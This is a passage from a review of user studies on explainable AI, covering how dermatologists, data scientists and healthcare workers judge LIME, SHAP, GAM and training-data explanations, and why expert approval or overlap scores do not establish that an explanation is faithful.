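The sufficient-subset photographs caused some concern because the highlighting left out parts of the lesion that had visible signs of cancer. The researchers' decision to highlight a fixed number of regions may have contributed to this. If five regions together cover 5,000 pixels, they can cover at most a quarter of a 20,000-pixel lesion, even if the model uses all of it. On a 2,000-pixel lesion, at least 3,000 of the highlighted pixels must be surrounding skin. Boggust and colleagues warn that a fixed number of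 features has this effect when the marked areas differ in size, as lesions do.

The dermatologist then saw photographs in which LIME highlighted only distant skin or artifacts, which are things in the picture unrelated to the lesion. In this dataset, the artifacts occurred only in photographs of benign lesions, so the model could use them to predict "benign". In a clinic, the same artifacts could appear next to a melanoma, and the model might miss it. The dermatologist tolerated a few such cases, but there were many. The dermatologist concluded, "I would discard the model," and by then distrusted it on every kind of photograph, including those that had looked good at first.

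### Two readings of the surrounding skin

The dermatologist thus treated reliance on skin outside the lesion as a possible insight in one group of photographs and as a fault in another. The groups differed in that the model also seemed to use the lesion in the first. But LIME shows only where the important regions are. A ruler, the tint of one hospital's camera or a faint change caused by cancer could each lead it to highlight the same patch. The dermatologist had to supply the reason, and based the hopeful explanation on medical knowledge of how melanomas spread. That explanation made the model's behaviour plausible but did not show that the model had detected a change caused by cancer.

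Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, had investigated the same problem without any attribution method. They blacked out the lesions in ISIC photographs and in a teaching collection, then trained and tested networks on the remaining images. Next they covered each lesion with a black rectangle to hide the shape of its border, then enlarged the rectangles to about 70% of the picture to hide the lesion's size, because melanomas are usually bigger than harmless moles. The networks' AUC, a measure of how well they ranked malignant above benign lesions, was still far above the 50% expected by chance, which is what they scored on completely black pictures. It was also higher than the 67% that 157 German dermatologists had achieved on a different set of 100 complete photographs.

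Bissoto and colleagues blame traces of how the photographs were taken, such as ink, rulers, gel bubbles and dark corners. They think it unlikely that the remaining skin contained real medical information, because the standard checklists for diagnosing melanoma include nothing that was still visible. This does not fully rule out the signs the dermatologist wondered about, which doctors do not yet know. However, networks trained on healthy skin did better than networks trained only on expert-drawn maps of the lesions' clinical features, and Bissoto and colleagues found this hard to explain except by a bias in the data.

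The experiment shows that the photographs contain usable signals outside the lesion. It does not show that the dermatologist's model used them, since that model was trained on whole pictures and could have learned from the lesions instead. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) reports that developers seldom crop out the surrounding skin because doing so can reduce accuracy, but accuracy would fall whether the skin held medical signs or artifacts. A more direct check would be to cover the artifacts in the photographs that worried the dermatologist and rerun the model. If many "benign" predictions changed, the dermatologist's reason for discarding the model would be sound. Boggust and colleagues do not report such a check.

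### An author of an attribution method examines its results

The second participant was an author of the method that Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, call Sufficient Input Subsets. It looks for the fewest words that would lead the model to the same decision on their own. If f(x) is the model's score for a review x, and τ is the score needed for the decision, the method seeks a small set of words S with

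f(x_S) ≥ τ

where x_S is the review with every other word masked by a neutral average value. Trying every combination would take too long. A program therefore masks whichever word lowers the score least, then does the same with the remaining words until all have gone. It restores them in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, and stops as soon as the score reaches τ. It can then set those words aside and search the rest of the review for another sufficient set.

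The researcher spent 45 minutes with Boggust and colleagues looking at how this method explained a network that rates the appearance of beers from written reviews. G was the set of sentences that annotators had marked as describing appearance. In most reviews, nearly all of the words the method selected (S) were in G, including "red", "copper" and "head". This made the researcher more confident in the method, because they reasoned that a good model uses the right words and a good explanation will therefore include them. The researcher had computed an equivalent score when developing the method, so this result partly repeated an earlier one.

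The researcher then noticed that the word "beautiful" was sometimes enough for a high rating. It should not be enough to judge appearance, because a reviewer could also call a taste beautiful. The wrong predictions included more cases of the model relying on general praise, which worried the researcher more. The researcher already knew that single words of praise could produce high scores, but had not noticed particular ones such as "beautiful" so quickly before. Carter and colleagues had reported a similar weakness in a different network, which rated aroma.

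The most novel discovery was that some reviews had incomplete or wrong annotations. The researcher found this by reading reviews where the prediction was correct but S lay entirely outside G. During the original project, the researcher had skimmed a long, unsorted file of reviews and never noticed the problem. The finding holds even if the attribution that led the researcher to these reviews was unfaithful, because anyone can read them and see that a relevant sentence is not marked.

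### Why overlap does not establish faithfulness

Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that any errors in the attribution method carry over to their scores, and they treat the method's accuracy as a separate research problem. But both verdicts depend on that accuracy. If LIME was wrong about what the melanoma model used, the many artifacts it highlighted don't show that the model is bad, and the dermatologist may have rejected the model for a fault it did not have.

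High overlap has the same weakness. A program that highlighted the darkest patch of every photograph, without using any model, would often score well because most lesions are darker than the skin around them. Its explanations would be identical for a good model and a useless one. This objection also applies to the researcher's confidence in Sufficient Input Subsets, because a program that picked out words about beer and colour could have achieved much the same overlap.

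Carter and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt that overlap is the right test. When they gave an aroma-rating network only the sentences that people had marked as relevant, its decision often changed. The network was evidently using other parts of the reviews, so a faithful explanation would have included words that the annotators left out, and scored lower on overlap as a result. They warn that an explanation can look unreasonable and still describe the model correctly.

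A better argument for their method is that the selected words are sufficient by construction, and anyone can mask the rest of the review to confirm the score. This does not prove that the original prediction depended on those words. A long review may contain several separate sets of words that are each sufficient, so deleting "beautiful" might change nothing. The masked review is also unlike anything in the network's training data.

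Overlap can also hide a bad reason, because it measures only location. If a model relies on "beautiful" in a sentence about appearance, that counts as agreement with the annotators, although the researcher considered this reliance a fault. The same can happen with photographs of skin lesions. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) points out that hair, gel bubbles and even rulers often lie on top of the lesion. A photograph could be classed as human-aligned even if the model relied on these objects, and a doctor who saw only the highlighted outline might approve.

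### What one expert's verdict can establish

The two interviews show that such a display is usable. A doctor could read it with the researchers' help, form an opinion in half an hour and give a reason for it. The doctor also asked useful questions that a developer could not have answered by checking only overall accuracy: how cancer spreads beyond its visible edge, which parts of a lesion the model ignored, and whether a fault was frequent or rare.

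It is unknown how often other dermatologists would reach the same verdict. In a pilot study reported in *Trust in Prediction Models* (Ooge and Verbert, 2021), four people with similar experience of predictive modelling looked at food price forecasts from the same simple model, a curve fitted to past prices. They rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 24 after each of eight views. Overall, two of them trusted the model and two did not. Prices in two of the countries were closely linked, but the forecast for one diverged from the past prices in the other. The two participants who distrusted the model had not expected this, and their trust fell sharply. Of the other two, one thought that events in one country might explain the divergence, and the other thought that the lines were not directly comparable. A second dermatologist could likewise have dismissed the surrounding skin at once, or accepted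 the artifacts as a minor flaw.

It is also unknown whether sorting by overlap works better than looking at ordinary examples. Boggust and colleagues reasonably argue that random photographs might not have revealed how often the model relied on the background, but they did not test this. Since the artifacts occurred only in benign photographs, someone who compared benign and malignant photographs side by side might have spotted the problem without LIME. The researcher believed that the method would have led to more discoveries in the original project, but that project was already over, so this was a guess. A fair comparison would give some experts the sorted display and others the same photographs in random order, for the same length of time.

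The interviews also could not show what the experts missed, because nobody had a complete list of the model's faults or of the wrong annotations. For example, if the model also relied on hairs lying across the lesions, the display gave the dermatologist little reason to suspect it.

### When the makers of a tool run the interview

People tend to rate a tool more favorably when its maker is present. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured this in 450 short interviews in Bangalore. In one experiment, they played the same video on two identical phones and told participants that one phone had the interviewer's new player. Participants were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer that phone as the other, and about five times as likely when the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator. In some groups, the interviewer's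 phone played a visibly worse video, and many participants still preferred it. The participants were rickshaw drivers and students, so the effect may differ in size for a doctor talking to engineers.

People may also prefer a tool because it is labeled new. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots that worked identically but were labeled "old" and "new". Up to 77% preferred the "new" version. The labels affected their performance less, although they missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse.

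Such politeness could also explain the dermatologist's rejection of the model. The researchers were presenting a tool for finding faults in models, and the model was there only for the demonstration, so criticizing it was a compliment to the tool. Repeated questions may add to the pressure. One participant told Ooge and Verbert that they seemed to be asking again to get a more decisive answer, and then reported growing confidence in their model.

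Researchers can reduce these effects. In *Dynamic Program Slices Change How Developers Diagnose Gradual Run-Time Type Errors* (2025), participants tried a debugging tool online without meeting its designers. In *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), participants filled in questionnaires with no experimenter present, and raters scored the completeness of results without knowing which system had produced them. The designers of that study consider questionnaire ratings of a product highly vulnerable to a wish to please, but not counts of behaviour or blind ratings. The mouse results suggest that behaviour can be affected too. In the dermatologist's case, the most vulnerable evidence is the remark that the display was "helpful" for deciding whether to trust the model, while anyone with the photographs can check whether the artifacts appear only in benign ones.

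### Why such studies are still worth doing

A large experiment with dermatologists is expensive, and its designers have to decide in advance what to measure. Interviewing one dermatologist for an afternoon can help them decide. For instance, the dermatologist tolerated a few bad cases, which suggests an experiment that varies how many bad cases participants see. Without the interview, the designers might have shown everyone one striking example and measured a reaction that would not last.

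Experts also find things that nobody planned to test. An experiment on praise words in beer reviews would have counted how many participants noticed them, and the faulty annotations might have gone unrecorded. Such a discovery doesn't need a large sample or a neutral interviewer, because another person can read the same reviews and check whether the annotators missed a sentence. The developer can then correct the annotations before training the next model.

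## Observing and interviewing data scientists who use explanation tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) prepared a dataset with known faults and watched data scientists work with it. Unlike the dermatologist's interviewers, they knew what their participants ought to find. Data scientists are also the people who use explanation tools most.

To choose realistic faults, Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what goes wrong when they build and evaluate models. Five of the common problems were in the data: missing values, changes over time, duplicate categories, features that repeat each other, and arbitrary groupings. The sixth was that it is hard to work out how to improve a model from a few of its mistakes. The researchers then observed eleven data scientists and surveyed 197 more people with experience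 of machine learning.

### The altered data and the two tools

Kaur and colleagues used the Adult Income dataset, a public collection of American census records from 1994. Models trained on it use features such as age, education and occupation to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Developers often fill in a missing value with the average for the whole dataset. To imitate this, they took 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000 and changed their ages to 38, the average age.

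This change has a large effect. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 2,500 earn more than $50,000, and 250 are really 38, including 80 of the high earners. After the change, about 490 records give the age as 38, and about 320 of them belong to high earners. The share of high earners at that age rises from 32% to 65%, while the shares at 37 and 39 hardly change. A model trained on these records learns to predict high earnings much more often at 38 than at 37 or 39.

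Six of the eleven participants used a generalised additive model, or GAM, which adds up one term for each feature:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours worked) + …

Here p is the predicted probability that someone earns more than $50,000, b is a constant, and each f is a curve or a set of steps fitted to the data. Each term depends on only one feature, so the software can plot it and show a user how much the age of 38 adds to the total. These plots are faithful because they show the model's own terms. *Position* (2026), which includes a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners, therefore leaves nine people who used only such readable models out of its results on how people check explanations.

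The other five participants used SHAP to explain a model made of many decision trees, which is too complicated to plot directly. A plot of SHAP's age scores against age looks much like the GAM's age curve, but the software has to calculate the scores after training. Both tools also rank the features by overall importance and show how each feature contributed to a single prediction. Both models were just over 90% accurate.

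### What the eleven participants noticed

Each participant received a tutorial and a notebook (an interactive document for running code) with the data, the model and one of the tools already set up. They explored these freely and then answered ten questions, six of them about the problems from the interviews. Kaur and colleagues marked generously, counting any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a wish for more tests, as noticing the problem.

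| Problem | How it appeared in the session | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Changes over time | A question on whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, after adjusting for inflation | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate kinds of employer | 1 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two columns with the same information | 3 |
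| Arbitrary bins | Weekly hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
| Debugging difficulties | A request to improve the model from explanations of 20 mistakes | 8 |

Kaur and colleagues report that each person noticed 2.5 problems on average, although the counts in their table give 2.6. Even these averages probably overstate how well the participants checked the data, because the two problems they noticed most often were not faults in the columns, and the question about 1994 strongly encouraged doubt. For the other four problems, the participants made 11 of 44 possible discoveries, an average of one per person.

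They were nevertheless confident. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of the plots 5.6 on average and the reasonableness of the explanations 5.0. Their ratings of trust in the tool rose from 3.70 before the questions to 3.90 after, but a change this small means little with eleven people.

The recordings show how some participants missed the faults. One saw that the age of 38 had the largest positive effect on income and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical comparison of averages, found that it matched the SHAP result for age, and said, "All's good!" The comparison couldn't have revealed the fault, because it used the same altered records as the model.

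In both cases the plot correctly showed that the model had learned to treat 38 as special. The participants wrongly took this as evidence that the pattern existed in the world. High confidence in an explanation can therefore be misplaced even when the explanation is faithful to the model.

Several participants also trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Two distrusted the tools and used them too little. One of them noticed that the plots had different scales, could not work out how SHAP calculated its scores, and wanted to go back and check every answer. A trust questionnaire might have recorded this participant's caution simply as dislike of the tool.

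The sessions thus record how many faults people missed and how they came to miss them. But every participant had an explanation tool, so the sessions can't show whether the tools helped or hindered. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) raises this objection and describes a new test of the missing-values fault, with participants who were mostly unlike Kaur's data scientists. Those who saw SHAP or GAM explanations detected the fault more often than those who saw only the model's predictions. The plots evidently contain useful information about this fault, which makes it more striking that seven of the eleven data scientists did not question the spike.

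### A survey with scrambled explanations

For the survey, Kaur and colleagues put the same data, models and tools online. Participants could not run their own code, but saw the results of commands that were common in the observed sessions. About half saw the explanations as the software produced them. For the rest, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the overall ranking and in the explanations of single predictions, so that the features that mattered least appeared to matter most. Each of the four groups (GAM or SHAP, normal or scrambled) had 46 to 51 people.

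GAM users answered more of the factual questions correctly than SHAP users, felt surer that they understood the plots, and found the task less demanding. The factual questions covered only what a plot displayed, such as which feature ranked third. A participant could therefore answer them all correctly from a scrambled explanation, and scrambling made no difference to these results.

Reading a value off a plot is easier than knowing what it means. When Kaur and colleagues asked what the score axis represented, only 5.6% of participants described it accurately for plots of single predictions, and only 1.9% did for each of the other two kinds of plot. About half did not understand it at all, and many of these thought the score was the model's prediction or the person's actual income class. Most of the others repeated the axis title. Some may have understood more than they took the time to write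 in a 44-minute survey, but the plots clearly weren't self-explanatory, even for people who knew machine learning.

Participants who saw scrambled explanations were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable as those who saw the real ones. One participant with a scrambled SHAP explanation combined college education, private employment, marriage and being white into a story about high earners, and concluded that it "makes actual sense". People who know something about incomes can tell a story like this about almost any ranking of these features, so their approval shows that the ranking is plausible but gives little indication of what the model used.

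Scrambling did lower participants' confidence that the *model* was reasonable, more so for GAM users than for SHAP users. Kaur and colleagues find this reassuring because it shows that people paid some attention to the content of the plots. However, the models were the same as in the normal groups, so the participants who became suspicious blamed the model for a fault the researchers had put into its explanation. In practice, a bad explanation could similarly lead a team to reject a good model.

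Few participants wrote down any suspicion, and scrambling the explanations did not noticeably change how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Across all groups, 18.3% gave it a low rating, 14.2% were neutral, and the other two-thirds thought it more or less ready. Many relied on the performance figures and their own experience. Later experiments, some with stricter controls, also tested altered explanations.

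Experience helped somewhat. People who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues call the links between experience and lower confidence strong, but the correlations were only −0.17 for confidence in the explanations and −0.27 for confidence in the model. Experience would account for about 3% and 7% of the variation. Some participants also didn't fit the pattern. One with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while one with four years' experience saw no red flags in a scrambled explanation.

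Participants' confidence that they understood the plots had a correlation of 0.49 with correct answers about them, so they had some idea of whether they could read a plot. Their confidence that the explanations or the model were reasonable did not track accuracy in this way.

### How teams settle disagreements with a model

Kaur's participants worked alone on a dataset they did not care about. At work, a data scientist can often ask a colleague who would know that nothing special happens to incomes at age 38. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews about this kind of collaboration with 22 practitioners from 20 companies. It distinguishes a model's builders from its "breakers", who look for problems in it, and its consumers, who use its predictions. Breakers include experts in the field, product managers and auditors.

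Some teams write down their expectations before they have a model. One data scientist in finance asks clients to describe in their own words what they think drives the outcome, then goes through the available variables with them. At a major bank, data scientists work with the compliance team to design features and justify the model. Later, builders and breakers choose test cases and agree in advance how the model should behave on them.

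P12, the head of machine learning at an internet company, builds certain expectations into the model. For example, people expect that better university grades will never lower an applicant's score. The team can force the model to satisfy

score(higher grade, all else equal) ≥ score(lower grade, all else equal)

for every applicant. The users then have a guarantee, and do not need to infer the model's behaviour from explanations of individual cases.

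To find mismatches, P2, who runs a consulting firm, looks at the features in order of importance. P2 finds that the first few are usually obvious and that surprises tend to begin around the fifth or sixth. Many of the practitioners had tried LIME and SHAP for individual predictions but were generally uneasy about them. P9, a data scientist in finance, found that LIME gave very different results from one run to the next. SHAP was consistent, but P9 was not sure that this was good enough. The doubt is sensible, because a consistent method can still be wrong.

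Once a team has found a mismatch, it has to decide whether the person or the model is wrong. P2 called a client's false belief about the data a "superstition", and said that most of what clients expect is true but some is folk wisdom. P12 suspected an expectation was wrong if forcing the model to meet it made the model much less accurate, but complained of having no good tools for finding out why.

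The pneumonia model shows how this test can mislead. A model forced to treat asthma as a risk would have predicted the hospitals' records less accurately, so the doctors' correct belief would have looked unfounded if judged by accuracy alone. Recognizing that the belief was correct required knowing how hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma.

Hong and colleagues found that the builder's own idea of the right answer often influences the decision. P18, the technology chief of a software company, thinks that experts are often slightly wrong, whereas a model can be wrong by orders of magnitude. P16, a doctor who builds medical models, said that in his organisation a person always reads a case before seeing the computer's recommendation, so that the computer can't bias the reading. But he also hoped to eventually recognise when the model was right and persuade people to follow it. An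 explanation chosen to persuade people needs an independent check of its faithfulness, because a plausible explanation can persuade them even if it misrepresents the model.

Explanations also affect how much people trust each other. P9 gave internal auditors and lawyers plots that they could pass on to their superiors. As the auditors and lawyers came to trust his team more, they gave it more freedom in choosing models and demanded less monitoring. P21, a design manager, worried that people who see colleagues trusting AI will build on it without checking, and end up with "layered assumptions on top of assumptions". The interviews did not test whether P9's plots were faithful, so they don't show whether the auditors were right to trust his team. Less monitoring would also make unfaithful plots harder to discover later.

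The interviews describe everyday work better than a one-hour session with census data can, but they rely on what people chose to say about it. Most of the 22 interviewees were data scientists, so the information about auditors, doctors and clients comes mainly from the people who build models for them.

### What practitioners want to know about training data

The age fault came from the training data, but the explanations revealed it only through its effect on a model. A ranking of training points might lead a developer to the bad records more directly. In *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023), six developers and four users of machine-learning systems discussed whether such rankings would help them. They worked in fields such as healthcare, recruitment and autonomous driving. None had heard of the method.

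The developers said bad data were often the main reason a model failed. They mentioned missing values, wrong labels, outdated records, and dates that software had read as numbers. They wanted help finding and correcting faulty data. One of them doubted that a single influential example would be informative in a large dataset and preferred to look at groups of examples.

The users mostly wanted to know when to trust a system. One doctor thought training cases similar to the current patient might help, but called looking at training data a luxury for people with time. The doctor also found existing heatmaps incomplete because they highlighted an area at the base of the lungs and the word for a collapsed lung, but did not show why the model had ruled out fluid around the lung, which can appear in the same place.

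*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) followed up these interviews with a survey of 31 developers. Each developer saw one mistake by a bird classifier and one by a credit-scoring model, and adjusted a mock debugging tool until it displayed the information they found most useful. They could rank training examples by the effect of removing them, changing their labels or giving them more weight. They could also choose how to measure the effect and how many examples to see, from one to ten.

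Developers chose ten examples about 64% of the time, and nobody chose one or two. Ten was the maximum, so some developers might have wanted more. They did not agree on anything else. They chose removing examples 38% of the time, giving them extra weight 39% of the time and changing their labels 23% of the time, and these differences could easily be due to chance. No developer chose to see how removing a single example affects the model's error, which is the combination in Koh and Liang's method.

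Their choices depended on what they already suspected. For example, a developer who thought the training photographs of a bird were too similar wanted to add more varied ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the tools should adapt to such hypotheses. However, a tool that displays only the evidence a developer asks for may leave a wrong hypothesis unchallenged. The survey could not measure this risk because it recorded which displays people preferred and did not test whether those displays led them to the real cause of the mistake.

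### Whether later studies have found over-trust again

In 2020, many data scientists were seeing these plots for the first time, but the tools have since become more common. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on practitioners, reports that since 2023 they have increasingly adapted LIME and SHAP explanations to their stakeholders' needs, but that many still lack support in using such toolkits appropriately. If data scientists over-trusted the plots mainly because they were new, that over-trust should have faded by now.

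*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included a comparison group, which the earlier sessions lacked. The researchers gave 119 practitioners a dataset of *Titanic* passengers and asked them questions about the data and a model that predicted who survived. One group worked without explanation tools, two had static plots from a GAM or SHAP, and two had interactive dashboards. People with static plots spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate.

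The questions were like this one: what change would reverse the model's prediction that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived? Raising the number of family members on board from three to five would reverse it. Changing the passenger's age to 70 wouldn't work for someone in first class, although it sounds right because older people were less likely to survive. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues argue that plots encourage people to stop at the first answer that seems good enough. The interactive dashboards did not solve this, and people found them harder to use.

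This result seems to conflict with the retest of the missing-values fault, in which SHAP and GAM plots helped, but the difference in tasks may explain it. The retest concerned a single fault that the plots made visible. The *Titanic* participants had to choose what to examine, and those without plots had more reason to explore the data. In exploratory analyses of the *Titanic* experiment, accurate answers tended to go with lower confidence and more scepticism.

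In the most recent observation study, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues watched 23 data scientists analyse the *Titanic* data with SHAP. The eleven novices let the plots guide their exploration, which the researchers see as a risk of over-reliance. The twelve experts started from their own hypotheses and consulted SHAP selectively. Yet the novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and the experts 74.2%. The groups were small and the scores varied widely, so this gap could be chance, but it gives no sign that the novices' approach made them less accurate in this study. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7.

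The "experts" were also rather young, since all the participants were between 21 and 30. Naqvi and colleagues sorted them mainly by a test of AI knowledge and checked the results in interviews. Earlier recruitment on public forums had brought 400 responses with high scores, but most of those interviewed knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. Kaur's 2020 survey had relied on people's own ratings of their experience. If an online survey did the same today, its results might partly reflect how well chatbots read SHAP plots, because participants could use them to answer the questions.

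Kaur is an author of the 2020, 2024 and 2026 studies, so they are not fully independent. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with news recommendation engineers, mentions over-trust in its literature review but cites the 2020 paper for it, so it adds no new evidence. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) provides better support. It examines several versions of SHAP in 3,735 instances of people working with a model. The explanations did not improve the analysts' performance, but they consistently raised their confidence.

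Over-trust has therefore appeared again, at least in the sense that people become more confident without becoming more accurate, but it is unclear how long it lasts. Kaur and colleagues suggested in 2020 that following data scientists for longer might reveal different behaviour. Someone who uses SHAP on the same company's data for a year will see some of its suggestions fail and may learn which plots to doubt, but may also get used to a spike at 38 and stop noticing it.

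## Experiments on explanations that describe the training data

The data scientists in Kaur's study had to infer a fault in the records from a spike in a plot. A developer could instead describe the records directly. Anik and Bunt tested this approach with potential users of a system, and the EXMOS project tested it with healthcare workers, who could also change the data and retrain the model.

### Turning a datasheet into an explanation

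Datasheets are a standard form in which the creators of a dataset document it for other developers. Anik and Bunt rewrote the form for lay readers. For a system that recognises facial expressions, users could read how many photographs the dataset contained and how an operator had labelled each one, by looking at the face and its context.

In a formative study, 17 people, only two of them experts in machine learning, took part in interviews and saw an early version of the explanations. Nine did not know that machine learning systems can be unfair. One reasoned that computers are accurate and should therefore be fair. Sixteen thought the explanations could affect their trust.

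After the interviews, Anik and Bunt lengthened nearly all the answers because three people had found them shallow. They also removed the questions about who had created, funded and maintained the dataset, because participants rated these as not very useful. An auditor might find them useful, since a dataset's funder can have an interest in what it contains. One of the two experts also wanted to remove the list of potential issues, expecting users to complain about it even if the system was fair.

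### Sound and poor data in four imaginary systems

The second study had 27 participants: nine "experts" with at least some experience of machine learning (such as a university course), eight people with a computing or engineering background, and ten with neither. They all read about the same four systems. The explanations for the bail recommendation and facial expression recognition systems contained obvious warning signs, such as small samples, uneven numbers of men and women, and known problems. The explanations for the university admissions and speaker recognition systems described fairly balanced data. Participants filled in a questionnaire after each system and were interviewed at the end.

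Participants trusted the systems with balanced data more, giving them a median trust score of 31 out of 42, compared with 26.5 for the others. The median fairness scores were 22.5 and 17.5 out of 28. Both differences were statistically significant. But even the systems with poor data scored slightly above the neutral points, which are 24 for trust and 16 for fairness. Participants rated the explanations equally informative in both cases, with a median of 6 out of 7. Expertise made no significant difference, although with groups of eight to ten people, the study could have detected only a large one.

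The difference in trust may not come entirely from the data, because nobody saw a bail system with balanced data or an admissions system with poor data. Someone who dislikes the idea of a computer recommending bail would have given that system a low score anyway. The interviews suggest that the data mattered. Of the 27 interviewees, 22 said their trust depended on what the explanations contained, and 18 named the demographic figures as the most influential part. One participant objected to a 3.7% error rate in the facial recognition data. Another had assumed a clever algorithm prepared the data and was disappointed to learn that online workers had done it.

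Four of the nine experts thought that people without their training would find the explanations hard to follow. Nobody in the other two groups agreed, apart from one person who had some difficulty with the English. These are only the participants' opinions, as Anik and Bunt did not test comprehension. The explanations may also have been easier to follow in the study than in practice, because participants spent about half an hour on the four explanations and questionnaires, which is probably much longer than they would spend on a real system's documentation.

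### EXMOS: healthcare workers change the data

*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) measured what people could do with information about the training data. Participants worked with a model that predicts diabetes from eight measurements, such as blood sugar, age and blood pressure. The training data came from 768 Pima women, members of a Native American people. The researchers chose this dataset because it has many false zeros and extreme values, and far fewer diabetic than healthy patients.

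The experiment compared three dashboards. The data-centric one showed the distribution of each measurement, warnings about unusual values and an overall data quality score. The model-centric one showed the importance of each measurement, calculated with SHAP, and rules that approximated the model's decisions. The third combined all these panels. Participants in every group had 15 minutes to make the model as accurate as possible by changing its training data. They could remove measurements or limit their values themselves, or let the program correct problems it had detected.

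Suppose a nurse opens the combined dashboard and sees that the model is right about 80% of the test patients. She also sees a warning about many zeros and a chart of diastolic blood pressures ranging from 0 to 122. She knows that no living patient has a blood pressure of 0, so the zeros must be missing readings. The importance panel shows her how much the model uses blood pressure, which helps her decide whether the problem is worth fixing. She opens the manual page, sets the limits to 27.8 and 106, and clicks to save and retrain. The program leaves out the patients outside those limits, trains a new model and redraws the dashboard. The accuracy might now be 82%, as on a sample screen in the study's questionnaire. The nurse can keep the change, undo it or try another.

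The number of pregnancies also has zeros, but those are real. If she excluded them too, the model would learn nothing from women who had never been pregnant. This is why the researchers wanted people with medical knowledge to make the changes.

| | Data-centric | Model-centric | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 27 | 18 |
| Participants who raised the model's accuracy | 59% | 40% | 89% |
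| Manual changes that raised it | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Automated corrections that raised it | 43% | 34% | 59% |
| Mouse hover time per successful manual change | 17.7 s | 42.2 s | 15.3 s |

The combined group was significantly more accurate than either of the others. The difference between the data-centric and model-centric groups could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Either the percentages or the group sizes published for these two groups are swapped, since 59.25% is 16 of 27 people and 40% is 10 of 25.

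Users of the combined dashboard reported a significantly higher workload on a standard questionnaire, which covers factors such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They also spent longer looking at the explanations, but then needed less time for each successful change. In separate interviews with 30 healthcare workers, some suggested starting with a simple summary and letting users open the details.

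The groups did not differ significantly on a quiz about the system or in their ratings of understanding and trust. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that the extra workload did not harm trust or understanding, but the groups were so small that the study could have missed a modest effect. In *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2023) credit the combined dashboard with the best results for trust and understanding as well, but the tests do not support this.

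### How much the higher accuracy shows

An improvement from 80% to 82% may reflect only a few patients; it would be three if the test set were a fifth of the data. Participants could retrain the model repeatedly and had to finish with their best result, so even arbitrary changes might have produced an improvement by luck. But a larger share of the combined group's individual attempts succeeded, so luck does not easily explain why that group did better.

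The participants who dropped out may be a bigger problem. The researchers randomly assigned 92 people to dashboards and excluded 22 who did not finish the task or the questions. An even split would have put about 31 people in each group, but only 18 remained in the combined group. If the heavier workload made less determined people give up, those who stayed would probably have done well with any dashboard.

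The experiment also does not isolate descriptions of data as cleanly as the group names suggest. The manual page showed the distribution of each measurement to everyone, including the model-centric group. That group lacked the warnings and the quality score. One interviewee with the model-centric dashboard saw the accuracy rise and said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher."

*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment in which 74 healthcare workers used the combined dashboard. Half could change the data only manually, and the other half only by choosing automated corrections. In the manual group, 84% improved the model, compared with 67% in the automated group. Trust did not change significantly in either group, and people with more accurate models did not reliably trust them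 more. Quiz scores rose significantly only in the manual group, but the two groups' gains did not differ significantly. Since everyone had the same dashboard, the experiment is better evidence about control over the data than about explanations.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of whether someone has corrected the data. A person could lower the score by rightly removing false readings, or raise it by removing patients who are hard to diagnose. In their discussion, Bhattacharya and colleagues ask whether healthcare experts should put accuracy or data quality first, though they had instructed participants to put accuracy first.

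### Checking a claim about data and a claim about a model

If the dashboard reports that 5% of the patients have a blood pressure of zero, anyone with the file can count those patients and check whether the figure is correct.

No such record exists for the claim that blood pressure is the model's third most important measurement. The model's code and parameters determine every prediction, but they do not include a list of reasons. A sceptic could shuffle the blood pressures among the patients and see how much accuracy falls, or remove the measurement and retrain. Both are new experiments on the model, and their results may differ. Shuffling creates patients with unlikely combinations of measurements, while retraining produces a different model, which may use another measurement to compensate for the missing one. If SHAP ranks blood pressure third and one of these tests ranks it sixth, the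 explanation may be wrong, or the two may be measuring different kinds of importance.

Data-centric explanations have an advantage because a developer can check that a description is accurate before asking participants what they think of it. Researchers can then study whether participants draw sensible conclusions from the description without wondering whether it misled them.

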